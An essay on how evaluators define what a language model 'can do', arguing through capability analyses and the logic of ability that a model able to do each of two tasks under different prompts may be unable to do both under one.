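# When a language model can do each of two tasks under different prompts but not both under one

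## What does it mean to say that a model can do a task?

A language model is a program that takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a continuation. How well it does a task depends a good deal on the prompt, and a prompt that suits one task may make the model worse at another. So a model may do task A under one prompt and task B under another, while no single prompt gets it to do both. Reading in a test report that a model "can do A" and "can do B" is therefore not enough to conclude that it can do A and B together, though readers will easily assume it can.

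The same thing happens with glasses. A woman who owns one pair for reading and another for distance can read the menu in her hand, and she can read the street sign across the road. But she can't read both with the same pair, because the reading pair blurs the sign and the distance pair blurs the menu.

Suppose a billing program uses a language model to add columns of twenty figures, and crashes if the reply contains anything besides a number. When prompted to write out its working, the model gets the total right 95 times in 100, but the reply includes the working. When prompted for a bare number, it always gives one, but the number is right only 30 times in 100. (These success rates are invented, and the model does no hidden reasoning before it answers.) Suppose also that every other possible prompt has one of these two faults. The model seems able to add twenty figures, and it can always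 answer with a bare number, yet no prompt gets it to do both at a tolerable rate. Explaining this requires first saying what "can" means in each case.

### The parts of a test

Testing whether a model can add two-digit numbers requires deciding which cases to try and what counts as getting them right. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, separate these choices. A test item, which they call a "query", is one case, such as the pair 23 and 34. The success condition determines which outputs count as doing the task on that item, here the number 57. Their running example is Kevin, whose job is to tell Ming vases from forgeries. Each vase is an item, and Kevin succeeds when his verdict agrees with what the testers already know. If they give him only Yuan vases, his score is evidence of his ability with Ming vases only to the extent that the two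 kinds are alike.

To test a language model on an item, such as a pair of numbers, we first have to turn the item into text. A prompting strategy is the rule for doing this. For example, one strategy turns any numbers x and y into the question "What is x + y?" Most prompting strategies are templates with a gap for the item, but in principle any function from items to inputs counts.

The prompting strategy is one of the background conditions, which are everything testers set up around the model, including the prompt, sampling settings, tools and surrounding software. Kevin's background conditions include the lighting and whether he may pick the vases up. With a language model, it is less obvious where the model stops and its conditions start. Harding and Sharadin count only the mathematical function from a list of tokens (word fragments) to a score for every token in the vocabulary as the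 model, so the rule that picks the next token from those scores is a background condition. They regard this line as a convention. They accept that whatever stays fixed across all tests may as well count as part of the model, and that very elaborate software around a model can make a new one. In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) care less about where testers draw the line but insist that they state it, because a fragile glass is still fragile in a padded box, but dropping the box tests the glass and the box together.

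A single right answer doesn't show that a model can do a task. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random, so it has some chance of producing any text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the chance of one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10<sup>47</sup>. Nobody would say that UNIFORM can do every task it might get right by chance. So a capability claim needs a reliability threshold, the success rate a model must reach on a task to count as able to do it. Harding and Sharadin name no figure. They think the right one varies with the capability, and that for hate speech, a single situation in which the model produces it may be cause for concern.

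### Why failure under one prompt shows little

In a dim room, Kevin will miss forgeries that he would catch in daylight, even though he hasn't lost his skill. Cognitive scientists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what that capacity yields on a given occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands that other people can hold false beliefs, because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. A language model can likewise fail because of the prompt's format or a restriction on the form of its answer. A model not trained to follow instructions may be unable to reply in the format of a false-belief test but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the alternative answers.

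The effect can be enormous, even in recent models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that a model plays level by level through a scaffold, which is software that supplies prompts, tools and memory and passes results between calls. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's own scaffold, which retains the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, has since measured a similar effect in a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with a scaffold that carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning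 between requests. The 62.7% alone would have been good evidence of how the model performs with that scaffold, but rather poor evidence of the model's limits.

A model that succeeds reliably under one set of conditions can do the task. Failure under one set doesn't show that it can't, because it might succeed under another, and there are far too many possible prompts to try them all. Evaluators therefore practise elicitation, the search for conditions under which a model shows what it can do. Harding and Sharadin apply this to comparisons between models. They would give each model the conditions that suit it best, because giving both the same prompt may be unfair. The prompt may hamper one more than the other, much as a dim room would be a greater handicap for the weaker-sighted of two vase experts.

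The cost of this practice is that a capability claim no longer means much unless one knows what the conditions were. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, put it bluntly: without its elicitation conditions, a claim about a capability is only a claim about a test configuration. They audited published evaluations of language models, and of the full-text articles on reasoning models just 21.2% disclosed whether the reasoning mode was on or off. (This doesn't show that the other articles reached wrong conclusions, and Gringras and Salahshoor say as much. It does mean that a reader often cannot tell which conditions a reported success or failure belongs to.)

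### The orthodox analysis

These considerations suggest a definition, which Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis and take to be what most machine-learning practitioners work with, whether or not they spell it out. A model is able to do a task if and only if there exists some set of background conditions in which it reliably does the task across test items. With $s(C)$ for the success rate under conditions $C$, and $t$ for the reliability threshold:

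$$\text{the model can do the task} \iff \text{there is some } C \text{ such that } s(C) \ge t$$

In the billing case, with a threshold of 90%, the model can add twenty figures because it scores 95% when the prompt asks for working. Its 30% score under the other prompt does not count against it, just as the dim room does not count against Kevin.

The orthodox analysis deals well with misleading failures but not with misleading successes. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model replies 57. The sum is right, but it is no evidence that the model can add. The same is true if the model is told to give a random number between 50 and 60 and 57 comes up by chance. Harding and Sharadin call these toy examples, and a prompt fixed on 57 would score well only on pairs that sum to 57. But the problem can be made general. Any function from items to inputs counts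 as a prompting strategy, including one that works out the sum itself and tells the model to repeat it. The success rate would then be close to 100% on every pair of numbers, and the orthodox analysis would imply that any model that can copy can also add.

### The conditional analysis

On the classic philosophical account, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), someone has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried to. Harding and Sharadin adapt this to language models without assuming that a model has intentions. On their conditional analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across test items: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at the task, then the model succeeds. They call meeting that if-clause "trying", but say that the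 choice of word doesn't matter. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) has since adopted the definition.

How does one find out whether an output is directed at a task? Harding and Sharadin propose a test in which the evaluator alters the input and watches the output. It has two halves:

- When the alteration matters to the task, the output should change.
- When the alteration makes no difference to the task, the output should stay the same.

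If a model is adding, replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, but rewording "What is 23 + 34?" as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should not. When the prompt says "output 57", replacing 23 with 24 leaves the answer at 57, so the output fails this test. When the prompt asks for a random number, replacing the plus sign with "plus" may well change the answer, which also fails. We can test the rival explanation, that the model is repeating a number on request, in the same way. If it is correct, changing the 57 in the instruction will change the output, but changing "output" to "say" won't.

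An output can pass this test without being correct, since a model can be adding and get the sum wrong. Directedness determines which outputs are counted, whether right or wrong. Suppose a model is given 100 sums, refuses 40, attempts the other 60 and gets 57 right. Its success rate is 57% over all the sums, but 95% over the outputs directed at addition. If the threshold is 90% and the model does no better under other conditions, it can't add according to the orthodox analysis but can according to the conditional analysis. The conditional analysis is stricter about flukes and more lenient about refusals. Harding and Sharadin welcome the leniency because they think that training a model on human preferences mostly makes it attempt harmful tasks less often, and leaves it about as good at them when it does try.

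Harding and Sharadin's account is hard to apply when a model doesn't attempt the task. If the model refuses all 100 sums, there are no answers from which to judge its ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution wherever a model "tries" on only a narrow range of items. They also concede that their account would have a problem with a model trained never to attempt hate speech under any prompt, because we would want to say that it had lost the ability. They mention a possible repair, but don't commit to it, which is to require that some action be practically available to the model by which it would do the task.

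The second half of the behavioural test is hard to apply to translation, because it relies on changes to the input that are irrelevant to the task, and translation allows very few of these. Behaviour also never fully settles which explanation is best, so Harding and Sharadin expect that evaluators will sometimes have to look inside the model.

Still, the test detects failures that an accuracy score alone does not show. Harding and Sharadin's example is BERT, an early language model that did well at judging whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped on examples designed so that the shortcuts would fail. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies something close to the second half of the test to newer models by presenting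 the same ordering problem in two ways. On the longest chains, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems right, but in 32.7% of the pairs it was right on one presentation and wrong on the other.

Voudouris and colleagues would object that both definitions look only for some conditions in which the model succeeds. They think of a capability as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, which one measures by finding how hard a blow the glass will stand. On their view, one should likewise chart how a model's success rate falls as sums get longer or need more carrying. The definitions don't distinguish a model that adds under nearly any prompt from one that adds under a single peculiar prompt. This seems a fair complaint about what they leave out, but if the worry is that somebody might get dangerous help from a model, one working prompt is enough. For a product in use, Harding and Sharadin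 offer a narrower notion, ability in a given deployment, which considers only the conditions that can really vary there.

Both the orthodox and the conditional analysis begin with "there exist some background conditions". Harding and Sharadin apply them to one capability at a time and do not discuss pairs. Under either analysis, "the model can do A" is true if some conditions $C$ work for A, and "the model can do B" is true if some conditions $C'$ work for B, but $C$ and $C'$ need not be the same. They are different in the billing case. The model can add twenty figures under a prompt that asks for the working, and it can answer with a bare number under a prompt that forbids the working.

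## Why does "can do A" and "can do B" not imply "can do both"?

Sometimes a person can also do each of two things but not both, and the logic is easier to see in that case. A woman in a chair can be sitting at noon or standing at noon, but she can't do both, because nobody can sit and stand at the same time.

Philosophers use the name "agglomeration" for the inference from "she can do A" and "she can do B" to "she can do A and B", which fails here. The name goes back to Bernard Williams, who discussed the same pattern with "ought" in place of "can" in "Ethical Consistency" (1965). Suppose a man has promised to sit with his mother in hospital on Saturday afternoon, and has also promised to help a friend move house that afternoon. He ought to keep each promise, but he can't keep both. If "ought" agglomerates, he ought to keep both. But if nobody ought to do what he can't do, it is false that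 he ought to keep both. Williams thought that both obligations could be real, so he kept the principle that "ought" implies "can" and rejected agglomeration. This was contentious, because logicians usually treat "ought" as a kind of necessity, and necessity does agglomerate. It is much easier to argue that "can" does not agglomerate.

English does little to mark the difference between having two abilities and being able to do two things together. "Ella can swim and play the piano" contains a single "can", but it doesn't suggest a piano in the pool. It means that Ella can swim and that Ella can play the piano. "Ella can pat her head and rub her stomach" describes one performance, and it would be a poor boast if she had to do the two in turn. The sentences differ in scope, which is how much of the rest "can" applies to:

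$$\text{Can}(A) \land \text{Can}(B) \qquad \text{versus} \qquad \text{Can}(A \land B)$$

Agglomeration is the step from the left formula to the right one. Anyone who hears "she can A and B" in the first sense and remembers it in the second has taken that step without noticing.

Oddly enough, "or" is often the clearer word for separate abilities. Willer, in *Two Puzzles about Ability Can*, imagines someone asking why we should hire Betty for a party. The answer is that she can balance a fishing rod on her nose or juggle hot potatoes with one hand. We take this to mean that she can do each trick, but we don't expect to see them at the same time. (Linguists call this the free choice effect. From here on, "or" is the logician's word, which carries no such suggestion and requires only that at least one of the two things be true.)

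Whether someone can do both also depends on the time allowed, which claims about ability often leave out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player has the general ability to serve even when she is miles from a court, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racket and a ball. "She can serve wide and she can serve down the middle" seems fine as a description of her general abilities, since she will do both many times over an afternoon. But when she is about to hit a particular serve, she can hit it either wide or down the middle, not both.

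### Possibility and necessity

The simplest theory of "can" is that it expresses possibility. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 1*, quotes an early version by Georg Henrik von Wright, who in 1951 took "Jones can speak German" to mean that it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German. Logicians define possibility using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might be. Something is possible ($\Diamond$) if it is true in at least one relevant world, and necessary ($\Box$) if it is true in every relevant world. Which worlds are relevant depends on what we hold fixed. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that he could speak Finnish, unlike an ape, if we held fixed only facts about his larynx and nervous system, but not if we also held fixed his lack of training.

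One counterexample is enough to prove that possibility does not agglomerate, meaning that "possibly A" and "possibly B" do not together imply "possibly both A and B". Suppose there are two relevant worlds, and a woman sits at noon in the first and stands at noon in the second. Then $\Diamond(\text{sit})$ is true because of the first world, and $\Diamond(\text{stand})$ is true because of the second. But $\Diamond(\text{sit} \land \text{stand})$ is false, because there is no world in which she does both at noon.

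Necessity does agglomerate. If A is true in every relevant world and B is too, then each of those worlds is one where both are true, so "A and B" is true in all of them.

Something is possible if it happens in at least one possible world. The world in which the model does A may not be the one in which it does B, so "can do A" and "can do B" do not together imply "can do both". A woman who can hum and can knit can very probably hum while she knits, but we infer that partly from what we know about humming and knitting, since the two abilities alone do not imply it.

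### Kenny's two objections

In works of 1975 and 1976, Anthony Kenny argued that ability is not a kind of possibility at all. His first objection is about luck. In most logics of possibility, whatever actually happens is possible:

$$A \to \Diamond A$$

If "can" expresses possibility in such a logic, then a person can do whatever she does. Kenny's counterexample is a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in his life but doesn't have the ability to hit it. Kenny also cites Pope Pius XII, who memorized speeches in English and gave them to American servicemen, though he could not speak English in the normal sense. Kenny says that he himself cannot spell "seize", because he guesses the order of the vowels and gets it right half the time. He allows that one success is enough to show ability when the feat is too hard to do by luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope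 over Niagara Falls.

The possibility theory can survive this objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the principle does not hold in K, a weaker standard logic, and one could say that ability obeys K. But Mandelkern points out a problem with this reply. If the relevant worlds are those that share certain facts with the actual world, then the actual world must be one of them, so whatever happens in it is possible. To avoid Kenny's counterexample of the darts player, we would have to hold fixed something that isn't a fact.

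His second objection is harder to avoid, because it concerns a principle that holds even in K:

$$\Diamond(A \lor B) \to (\Diamond A \lor \Diamond B)$$

Suppose Leo has a shuffled pack of cards face down. He can pick a card that is either red or black, since every card is one or the other, but he can't pick a red card on request, or a black one. This would be impossible if "Leo can do it" meant "Leo does it in some relevant world". There would be a relevant world in which he picks a red or black card. If the card in that world is red, he would count as able to pick a red card, and if it is black, he would count as able to pick a black one.

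Kenny also gives a darts example, in which a player is sure of hitting the board but can't reliably hit the top half or the bottom half when asked. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, notes that the areas can be made as small as one likes. A player who can hit the board can hit one or another of its square millimetres, but there may be no particular square millimetre that the player can hit.

Kenny's card case is about "or", not agglomeration. It counts against the possibility theory because the "or" inference is valid for possibility and seems to be invalid for ability. Agglomeration is invalid for both, so it can't be used to tell them apart. The card case does show something related about inability. The "or" principle is equivalent to saying that if Leo can't do A and can't do B, then he can't do "A or B". Leo can't pick red on request, and he can't pick black on request, but he can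 pick a card that is red or black. So the cards show that inabilities don't combine, just as the woman in the chair shows that abilities don't.

Kenny comes closest to the "and" problem in a passage that Mandelkern quotes. He considers whether ability might be a kind of necessity, where the relevant worlds are those in which a person exercises all his abilities. He then notices that John can be a smoker and can also be a non-smoker, and there is no world in which he both smokes and does not smoke. The example of the woman in the chair raises the same problem. If abilities agglomerated, someone who had several could always exercise them all together.

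### Brown's open actions

Kenny himself suggested separating the possibility from the doing, so that "I can bring it about that A" becomes "it is possible that I bring it about that A". Mark Brown developed the idea in 1988. Mandelkern (2024), in *Week 2*, explains how it works. A person has a number of open actions, and each action has a range of outcomes, which are the worlds that might result from it. She can do A if at least one of these actions would guarantee A:

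$$\text{Can}(A) \iff \text{some open action } x \text{ is such that } A \text{ is true in every outcome of } x$$

This answers both of Kenny's objections. The hopeless darts player may hit the bull, but no throw open to him guarantees it. Drawing a card guarantees that Leo gets a red or black one, but nothing he can do guarantees a particular color.

One example shows that both inferences fail on Brown's analysis. Suppose it is a quarter to five, and the bank and the post office both close at five. The bank is up the left-hand road and the post office is up the right. A woman will reach the first building in time whichever road she takes, but whether she also reaches the other before it closes depends on the queue.

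| Open action | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Take the left-hand road | Bank only, or bank and post office |
| Take the right-hand road | Post office only, or bank and post office |

She can get to the bank by going left and to the post office by going right, because both possible outcomes of each choice include that place. But neither road guarantees that she gets to both, so agglomeration fails. Ability also doesn't distribute over "or". Going left guarantees that she gets either to the bank only or to both places, but no road guarantees either of those outcomes in particular.

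Unlike sitting and standing, the two errands are compatible, since she might complete both whichever road she takes. The plain possibility theory therefore implies that she can do both. On Brown's analysis she can't, because no single action ensures both results. So on that analysis, being able to do each of two compatible things does not imply being able to do both.

Logicians classify operators such as "can", "must" and "ought" by the axioms they obey. Two of the usual axioms concern "and":

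$$\text{M:} \quad \text{Can}(A \land B) \to (\text{Can}(A) \land \text{Can}(B))$$

$$\text{C:} \quad (\text{Can}(A) \land \text{Can}(B)) \to \text{Can}(A \land B)$$

C is agglomeration, and M is its converse. Both hold for necessity. M holds for Brown's "can" because an action that guarantees A and B together guarantees each of them. It also holds for plain possibility, because a world in which A and B are both true is a world in which each is true. C holds for neither. On either theory, someone who can do both things can do each of them, but the reverse does not follow.

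Kenny would not have accepted M without restriction. He says that the President of the United States has the power to destroy Moscow, but does not have the power to bring it about that Moscow is either in ruins or not in ruins, because nobody brings that about. M implies that he does have this second power, because if B follows from A, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so anyone who can do A can do "A and B", and by M can do B. On Brown's analysis, the President has the power trivially, since every action has "in ruins or not in ruins" among its guaranteed results. Mandelkern finds the example persuasive for "can bring it about that" and less clearly so for plain "can". Adding to Brown's definition that the result must not be inevitable would rule out the power Kenny denies, but M would no longer hold. The dispute makes no difference to tasks like getting to the bank, which is not inevitable.

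Brown's analysis has a more serious difficulty with "can't". In the model, it is false that the woman can get to both places, so on Brown's analysis "she can't get to both" is true. But if the queue is usually short, telling her this would be misleading. Mandelkern gives a similar case in which someone is about to draw a card and wins if it is a club. No action guarantees a win, but "I can't win" does not seem right either. He suggests that ability may be "gappy". "Can" seems to imply reliable success and "can't" reliable failure, which leaves many cases in between. If this is right, then when agglomeration fails, we should not say that she can do both, but we also should not say that she can't unless we have some further reason to think so.

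### The rival accounts

The competitors to Brown's analysis were developed mainly to deal with luck, trying and Kenny's "or". We have to work out from their definitions whether "can do A" and "can do B" together imply "can do both".

On the universal account, someone can do A if A is true in every relevant world. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (*Agentive Modals*, 2016) and Willer count Brown among its supporters because Brown requires A to be true in every outcome of an action. But Brown first lets the person choose the action, which matters a great deal for agglomeration. Without that choice, "can" behaves exactly like necessity, so abilities agglomerate: if the woman could sit at noon and could stand at noon, she could do both at once. In fact, she couldn't have both abilities, because she would have to be sitting and standing at once in every relevant world. This seems to me a decisive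 objection to the universal account without the choice of action.

Mandelkern and colleagues reject it for a different reason. They argue that it gives the wrong meaning to "cannot but". "Ginger cannot but eat another cookie" would mean only that she eats another one in some relevant world, not that she is compelled to.

On the simple conditional analysis, the classic account from the previous section, someone can do A when she would do A if she tried to. Mandelkern and colleagues state it with Robert Stalnaker's theory of conditionals, on which "if X were so, A would be so" is true when A is true in the closest world to ours in which X is true. Even if the woman gets to the bank in the closest world where she tries to get to the bank, and to the post office in the closest world where she tries to get to the post office, she might not get to both in the closest world where she tries to get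 to both. Agglomeration therefore fails on this analysis.

M also fails, for the same reason. Jaster describes a pianist, Peter, who can play "Pour Élise" from start to finish without a mistake but always stumbles when he tries to play only the middle part. He would play the whole piece, including the middle, if he tried to, but he would not play the middle if he tried to play just that. So on the simple conditional analysis, he can play the whole piece but not the middle.

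Mandelkern and colleagues raise a similar problem with breathing. David can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but if he tried to, he would concentrate on his breathing and it would stop being normal. Their own theory, the act conditional analysis, is designed to allow for this. On this analysis, someone can do A if there is a practically available action such that she would do A if she tried to perform that action. David can breathe normally because he would do so if he tried to work on a paper. An action is practically available, roughly, if the person could reasonably settle on it as a way of doing A or of not doing A, which usually requires her to know that it is one. Suppose Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize. She can press any of them, but in the ordinary sense we wouldn't say that she can win the prize, because she doesn't know which button to press.

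Abilities don't agglomerate on this analysis, because the action that would lead to A and the action that would lead to B may be different. M does hold. If trying some action would lead her to do both A and B, then trying it would lead her to do A. (Mandelkern and colleagues let the available actions vary with the ability under discussion, so these verdicts assume that we hold the list of actions fixed.)

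More surprisingly, the "or" inference is valid too. If Leo tried to draw a card, then in the closest world where he tried, he would draw a red card or a black one. The card has only one colour in that world, so either he can draw a red card or he can draw a black one. Mandelkern and colleagues accept this for specific abilities, though they say there may be no fact of the matter about which of the two claims is true. For general abilities, they agree with Kenny that the inference fails. Leo may be able to draw a red or black card in enough normal situations without being able to draw a red one in enough of them or a black one in enough of them.

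So for specific abilities, the act conditional analysis gives the same results as plain possibility. This is because, as Mandelkern and colleagues point out, one could restate their theory as a possibility theory in which the relevant worlds are those that would result from trying each available action. They consider the restatement artificial, but it makes it easy to see why agglomeration fails. A may happen in one of those worlds and B in another, even if both happen in none, just as the woman sat in one world and stood in another.

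Jaster's own theory is the success view. Someone has the ability to do A if she does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do A. This explains Kenny's cases. The hopeless darts player hits the bull in very few of the situations in which he intends to, and Leo draws a red card in only about half of the situations in which he intends to. Agglomeration again involves different sets of situations, because those in which she intends to do both A and B are not all of those in which she intends to do A, or all of those in which she intends to do B. A waiter who nearly always carries a full tray safely when he intends to, and nearly always gets through a crowded room quickly when he intends to, may drop the tray whenever he intends to do both.

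Peter is an awkward case for the success view because he seems to have some ability to play the middle part. Jaster responds with a weaker sense of ability, which requires only that *some* intention leads to A in a sufficient proportion of situations, and that doing A in response to that intention counts as a success. Peter can play the middle part in this sense, because he plays it when he intends to play the whole piece, but he still can't play it on request. If we ignore the condition about success, the weaker sense restores M, because an intention that reliably leads to both results reliably leads to each. It doesn't restore agglomeration, because different intentions may lead to A and to B.

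| Account of "can" | Agglomeration (C) | Converse (M) | "Or" inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain possibility | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Universal account | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Brown's open actions | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Simple conditional analysis | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Act conditional analysis (specific abilities) | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Success view, intention to do that very thing | Fails | Fails | Fails |
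| Success view, some intention or other | Fails | Holds | Fails |

### Defending plain possibility

Some philosophers think Kenny was too quick to reject the view that ability is a kind of possibility. *Ability and possibility* (Schwarz 2020) starts with Maisy, who wants to open a safe but doesn't know the combination. Most of us would say that she can't open it. But she can dial any number, including the right one, so there are relevant worlds in which she opens the safe, which seems to imply that she can.

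Schwarz argues that both judgements are correct because the sentence is ambiguous. Maisy can open the safe "effectively", since she can do something that would in fact open it. She can't open it "transparently", which roughly means being able to open it simply by deciding to. He holds that "can" means "in some relevant world" on both readings, but that the readings differ in which events count as opening the safe. Maisy opens it in some relevant worlds, but only by accident, so she can open it only if accidental openings count.

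The same approach works for Kenny's examples. If accidental hits don't count, the darts player's lucky throw doesn't show that he can hit the bull. In every relevant world where Leo draws a red card, he does so by accident, and the same is true of black cards. But in plenty of relevant worlds he draws a red-or-black card, and it is no accident that the card is red or black. So he can't draw a red card and can't draw a black card, but he can draw a red-or-black card, even though "can" still expresses possibility. The "or" inference appears to fail because a person may do "A or B" non-accidentally without doing either one non-accidentally.

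Willer also takes "can" to express possibility, but he argues that ability requires a possible action, whereas the claim that a dart can hit a board requires only a possible state of affairs. Mary can hit the board if some action available to her is guaranteed to result in her hitting it. It doesn't follow that she can hit the top half or that she can hit the lower half. If the dart can hit the board, though, it does seem to follow that it can hit one half or the other.

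This is close to Brown's analysis, but Willer treats "can't" differently. He observes that "Mary cannot hit the bullseye, but she might" sounds odd, though it should sound fine if "can't" only meant that she had no guaranteed way of hitting it. On his view, "she can't" means that no action available to her could produce the result. So it is neither true that the woman with two errands can get to both the bank and the post office nor true that she can't, which is the gap Mandelkern described.

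Agglomeration, the inference from "can do A" and "can do B" to "can do both", fails whether Kenny or his critics are right about the cards. The woman in the chair sits in one possible world and stands in another, and she does neither by accident, but it doesn't follow that she can do both at once.

### One action for both results

A closely related inference is valid. Suppose the woman with separate glasses for the menu and the street sign also owns bifocals. If she put them on, the menu would be clear, and if she put them on, the sign would be clear. It follows that if she put them on, both would be clear.

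Writing $X > A$ for "if X were so, A would be so", the valid inference is:

$$(X > A) \land (X > B) \;\to\; X > (A \land B)$$

On Stalnaker's theory, the proof is that A and B are each true in the single closest world where X is true, so "A and B" is true in that world. David Lewis's theory allows several worlds to be equally close, but A and B must each be true in all of them, so the earlier proof for necessity still works. In effect, "would" expresses necessity within the worlds that the if-clause selects.

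The inference works with "would" but not with "might". If someone tossed a coin, it might land heads and it might land tails, but it could not land both. One version of the conditional analysis, which Mandelkern attributes to Charles Cross, uses "might". On that version, being able to do A and being able to do B does not imply being able to do both, even when the two conditionals share an if-clause. The inference also fails with "usually", because two results that each usually follow from an action may not usually follow together.

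It also matters that the if-clause really is the same. One might hope to create a shared if-clause by combining two different ones. But if the reading glasses would make the menu clear and the distance glasses would make the sign clear, it doesn't follow that wearing one pair on top of the other would make anything clear. Adding to an if-clause can make a true conditional false. (A friend with good eyesight could read out the sign while the woman reads the menu, but then it is the pair of them who can read both.)

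It also doesn't follow that she can't read both by changing glasses halfway through. Reading the menu, changing glasses and then reading the sign may well guarantee that she reads both if the menu and the sign stay where they are, but it may not if she is on a bus that is about to pass the sign. The two original conditionals are the same in either case, so we can't infer from them whether changing glasses would work.

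The difference comes down to the order in which we choose the actions and state the results. Separate abilities give us only the first of these claims, while the second is enough for the ability to do both:

$$\text{there is an } X \text{ with } X > A, \text{ and there is a } Y \text{ with } Y > B$$

$$\text{there is an } X \text{ with } X > A \text{ and } X > B$$

The reading glasses and the distance glasses make the first claim true. The second requires something like the bifocals.

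## How does the failure arise when the options are prompts?

Choosing a prompt for a language model is rather like choosing which glasses to wear. The distance glasses bring the street sign into focus every time, but under most prompts a model does a task only some of the time. Whether it counts as able to do the task depends on the success rate we require, so abilities can fail to combine in ways that don't arise with glasses.

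Suppose a travel agency uses a language model to work out the total cost of a trip from a price list (task A) and to summarize an itinerary in at most fifty words (task B). The agency has three prompts. Prompt p tells the model to go through everything step by step, which makes its totals accurate but most of its summaries too long. Prompt q tells it to be brief, which keeps the summaries short but leads it to skip steps in the arithmetic. Prompt r combines the two, telling the model to be thorough with figures and brief with everything else.

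| Prompt | Success rate on totals (A) | Success rate on summaries (B) |
|---|---|---|
| p (step by step) | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| q (brief) | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| r (merged) | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The rates are imaginary, and for the moment we can suppose that there are no other prompts.

### Three meanings of "can do both"

Harding and Sharadin define ability for one task at a time. There are at least three ways to extend their definition to two tasks, and they give different answers for the agency. Let $s_A(x)$ be the model's success rate on A under prompt $x$, $s_B(x)$ its success rate on B, and $t$ the threshold. The symbol $\exists$ means "there is".

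The model has **separate abilities** if some prompt reaches the threshold on A, and some prompt, perhaps a different one, reaches it on B:

$$\exists x \; s_A(x) \ge t \;\land\; \exists y \; s_B(y) \ge t$$

It has **shared-prompt ability** if one fixed prompt reaches the threshold on both tasks when the model gets each item alone:

$$\exists x \; \big( s_A(x) \ge t \;\land\; s_B(x) \ge t \big)$$

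**Joint performance** requires the model to do both tasks in a single run. Imagine that a customer sends in a booking that contains a price list and an itinerary, and wants one reply with the right total and a summary of at most fifty words. If $s_{AB}(x)$ is the proportion of such runs in which the reply gets both right, the model is capable of joint performance when:

$$\exists x \; s_{AB}(x) \ge t$$

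Which of these the agency needs depends on how it works. If its staff handle price lists in the morning and itineraries in the afternoon, they can change the prompt in between, so separate abilities are enough. If the agency has built one prompt into its website, it needs shared-prompt ability. If customers send whole bookings for a single reply, it needs joint performance.

At a threshold of 0.8, the model has both separate abilities, because p is good enough for totals and q is good enough for summaries. It has no shared-prompt ability, because p falls short on summaries, q on totals, and r on both. At a threshold of 0.7, the same model with the same prompts has shared-prompt ability, because r is good enough for both tasks.

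One can work out in general where the two notions come apart. Separate abilities hold at any threshold up to the lower of the two best scores. To find the limit for shared-prompt ability, we take each prompt's worse score and look for the prompt on which it is highest. The second figure can't exceed the first:

$$\max_x \min\big(s_A(x), s_B(x)\big) \;\le\; \min\big(\max_x s_A(x), \max_x s_B(x)\big)$$

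No single prompt can do better on either task than the best prompt for that task. For the agency, the best single prompt for both tasks scores 0.70 on its weaker task, while the best prompt for each task scores at least 0.90 on that task. So at any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.90, the model can do each task under some prompt but can't do both under the same one.

Shared-prompt ability implies separate abilities, since we can use the same prompt for each task. Joint performance, where one reply does both tasks, doesn't quite imply that the model can do each task alone. If 80% of replies to bookings get everything right, then at least 80% contain the right total and at least 80% contain a short enough summary. But the model might write good summaries only after it has worked through the prices, and do badly when it gets an itinerary alone. Similarly, Peter, the pianist, could play the whole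 piece but not the middle part by itself.

Real models have far more than three possible prompts, so if the agency stops after trying r, it hasn't shown that no shared prompt exists. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) proposes searching for capabilities automatically with soft prompts, which are lists of numbers used in place of words. A program adjusts the numbers gradually to raise the score. The paper argues that a model trained by the same kind of adjustment cannot hide features of its workings from a soft prompt. That seems too strong as a claim about what a search will find, since the search may stop at a prompt that scores better than similar prompts but not as well as some very different one.

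Still, one could adjust a soft prompt for totals and summaries together. If the best result was still below 0.8 on either task, that would be better evidence against shared-prompt ability than the failure of r. If it reached 0.8 on both, the agency would know that some input works for both, but perhaps not which words to type, because a soft prompt need not correspond to any text.

### How often the model gets both right

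How often will a reply under r have both the right total and a short enough summary? If the model succeeds at each part of a booking as often as it does when given that task alone, then out of 100 replies, 25 will have the wrong total and 30 will have a summary that is too long.

In the worst case, no reply has both faults. Then 55 replies have one fault or the other, and only 45 are fully right. In the best case, every reply with a wrong total also has a summary that is too long. Then only 30 replies are faulty, and 70 are right. So the joint success rate lies between 0.45 and 0.70. In general, if the rates for the two tasks in the same run are $a$ and $b$:

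$$\max(0,\; a + b - 1) \;\le\; s_{AB} \;\le\; \min(a, b)$$

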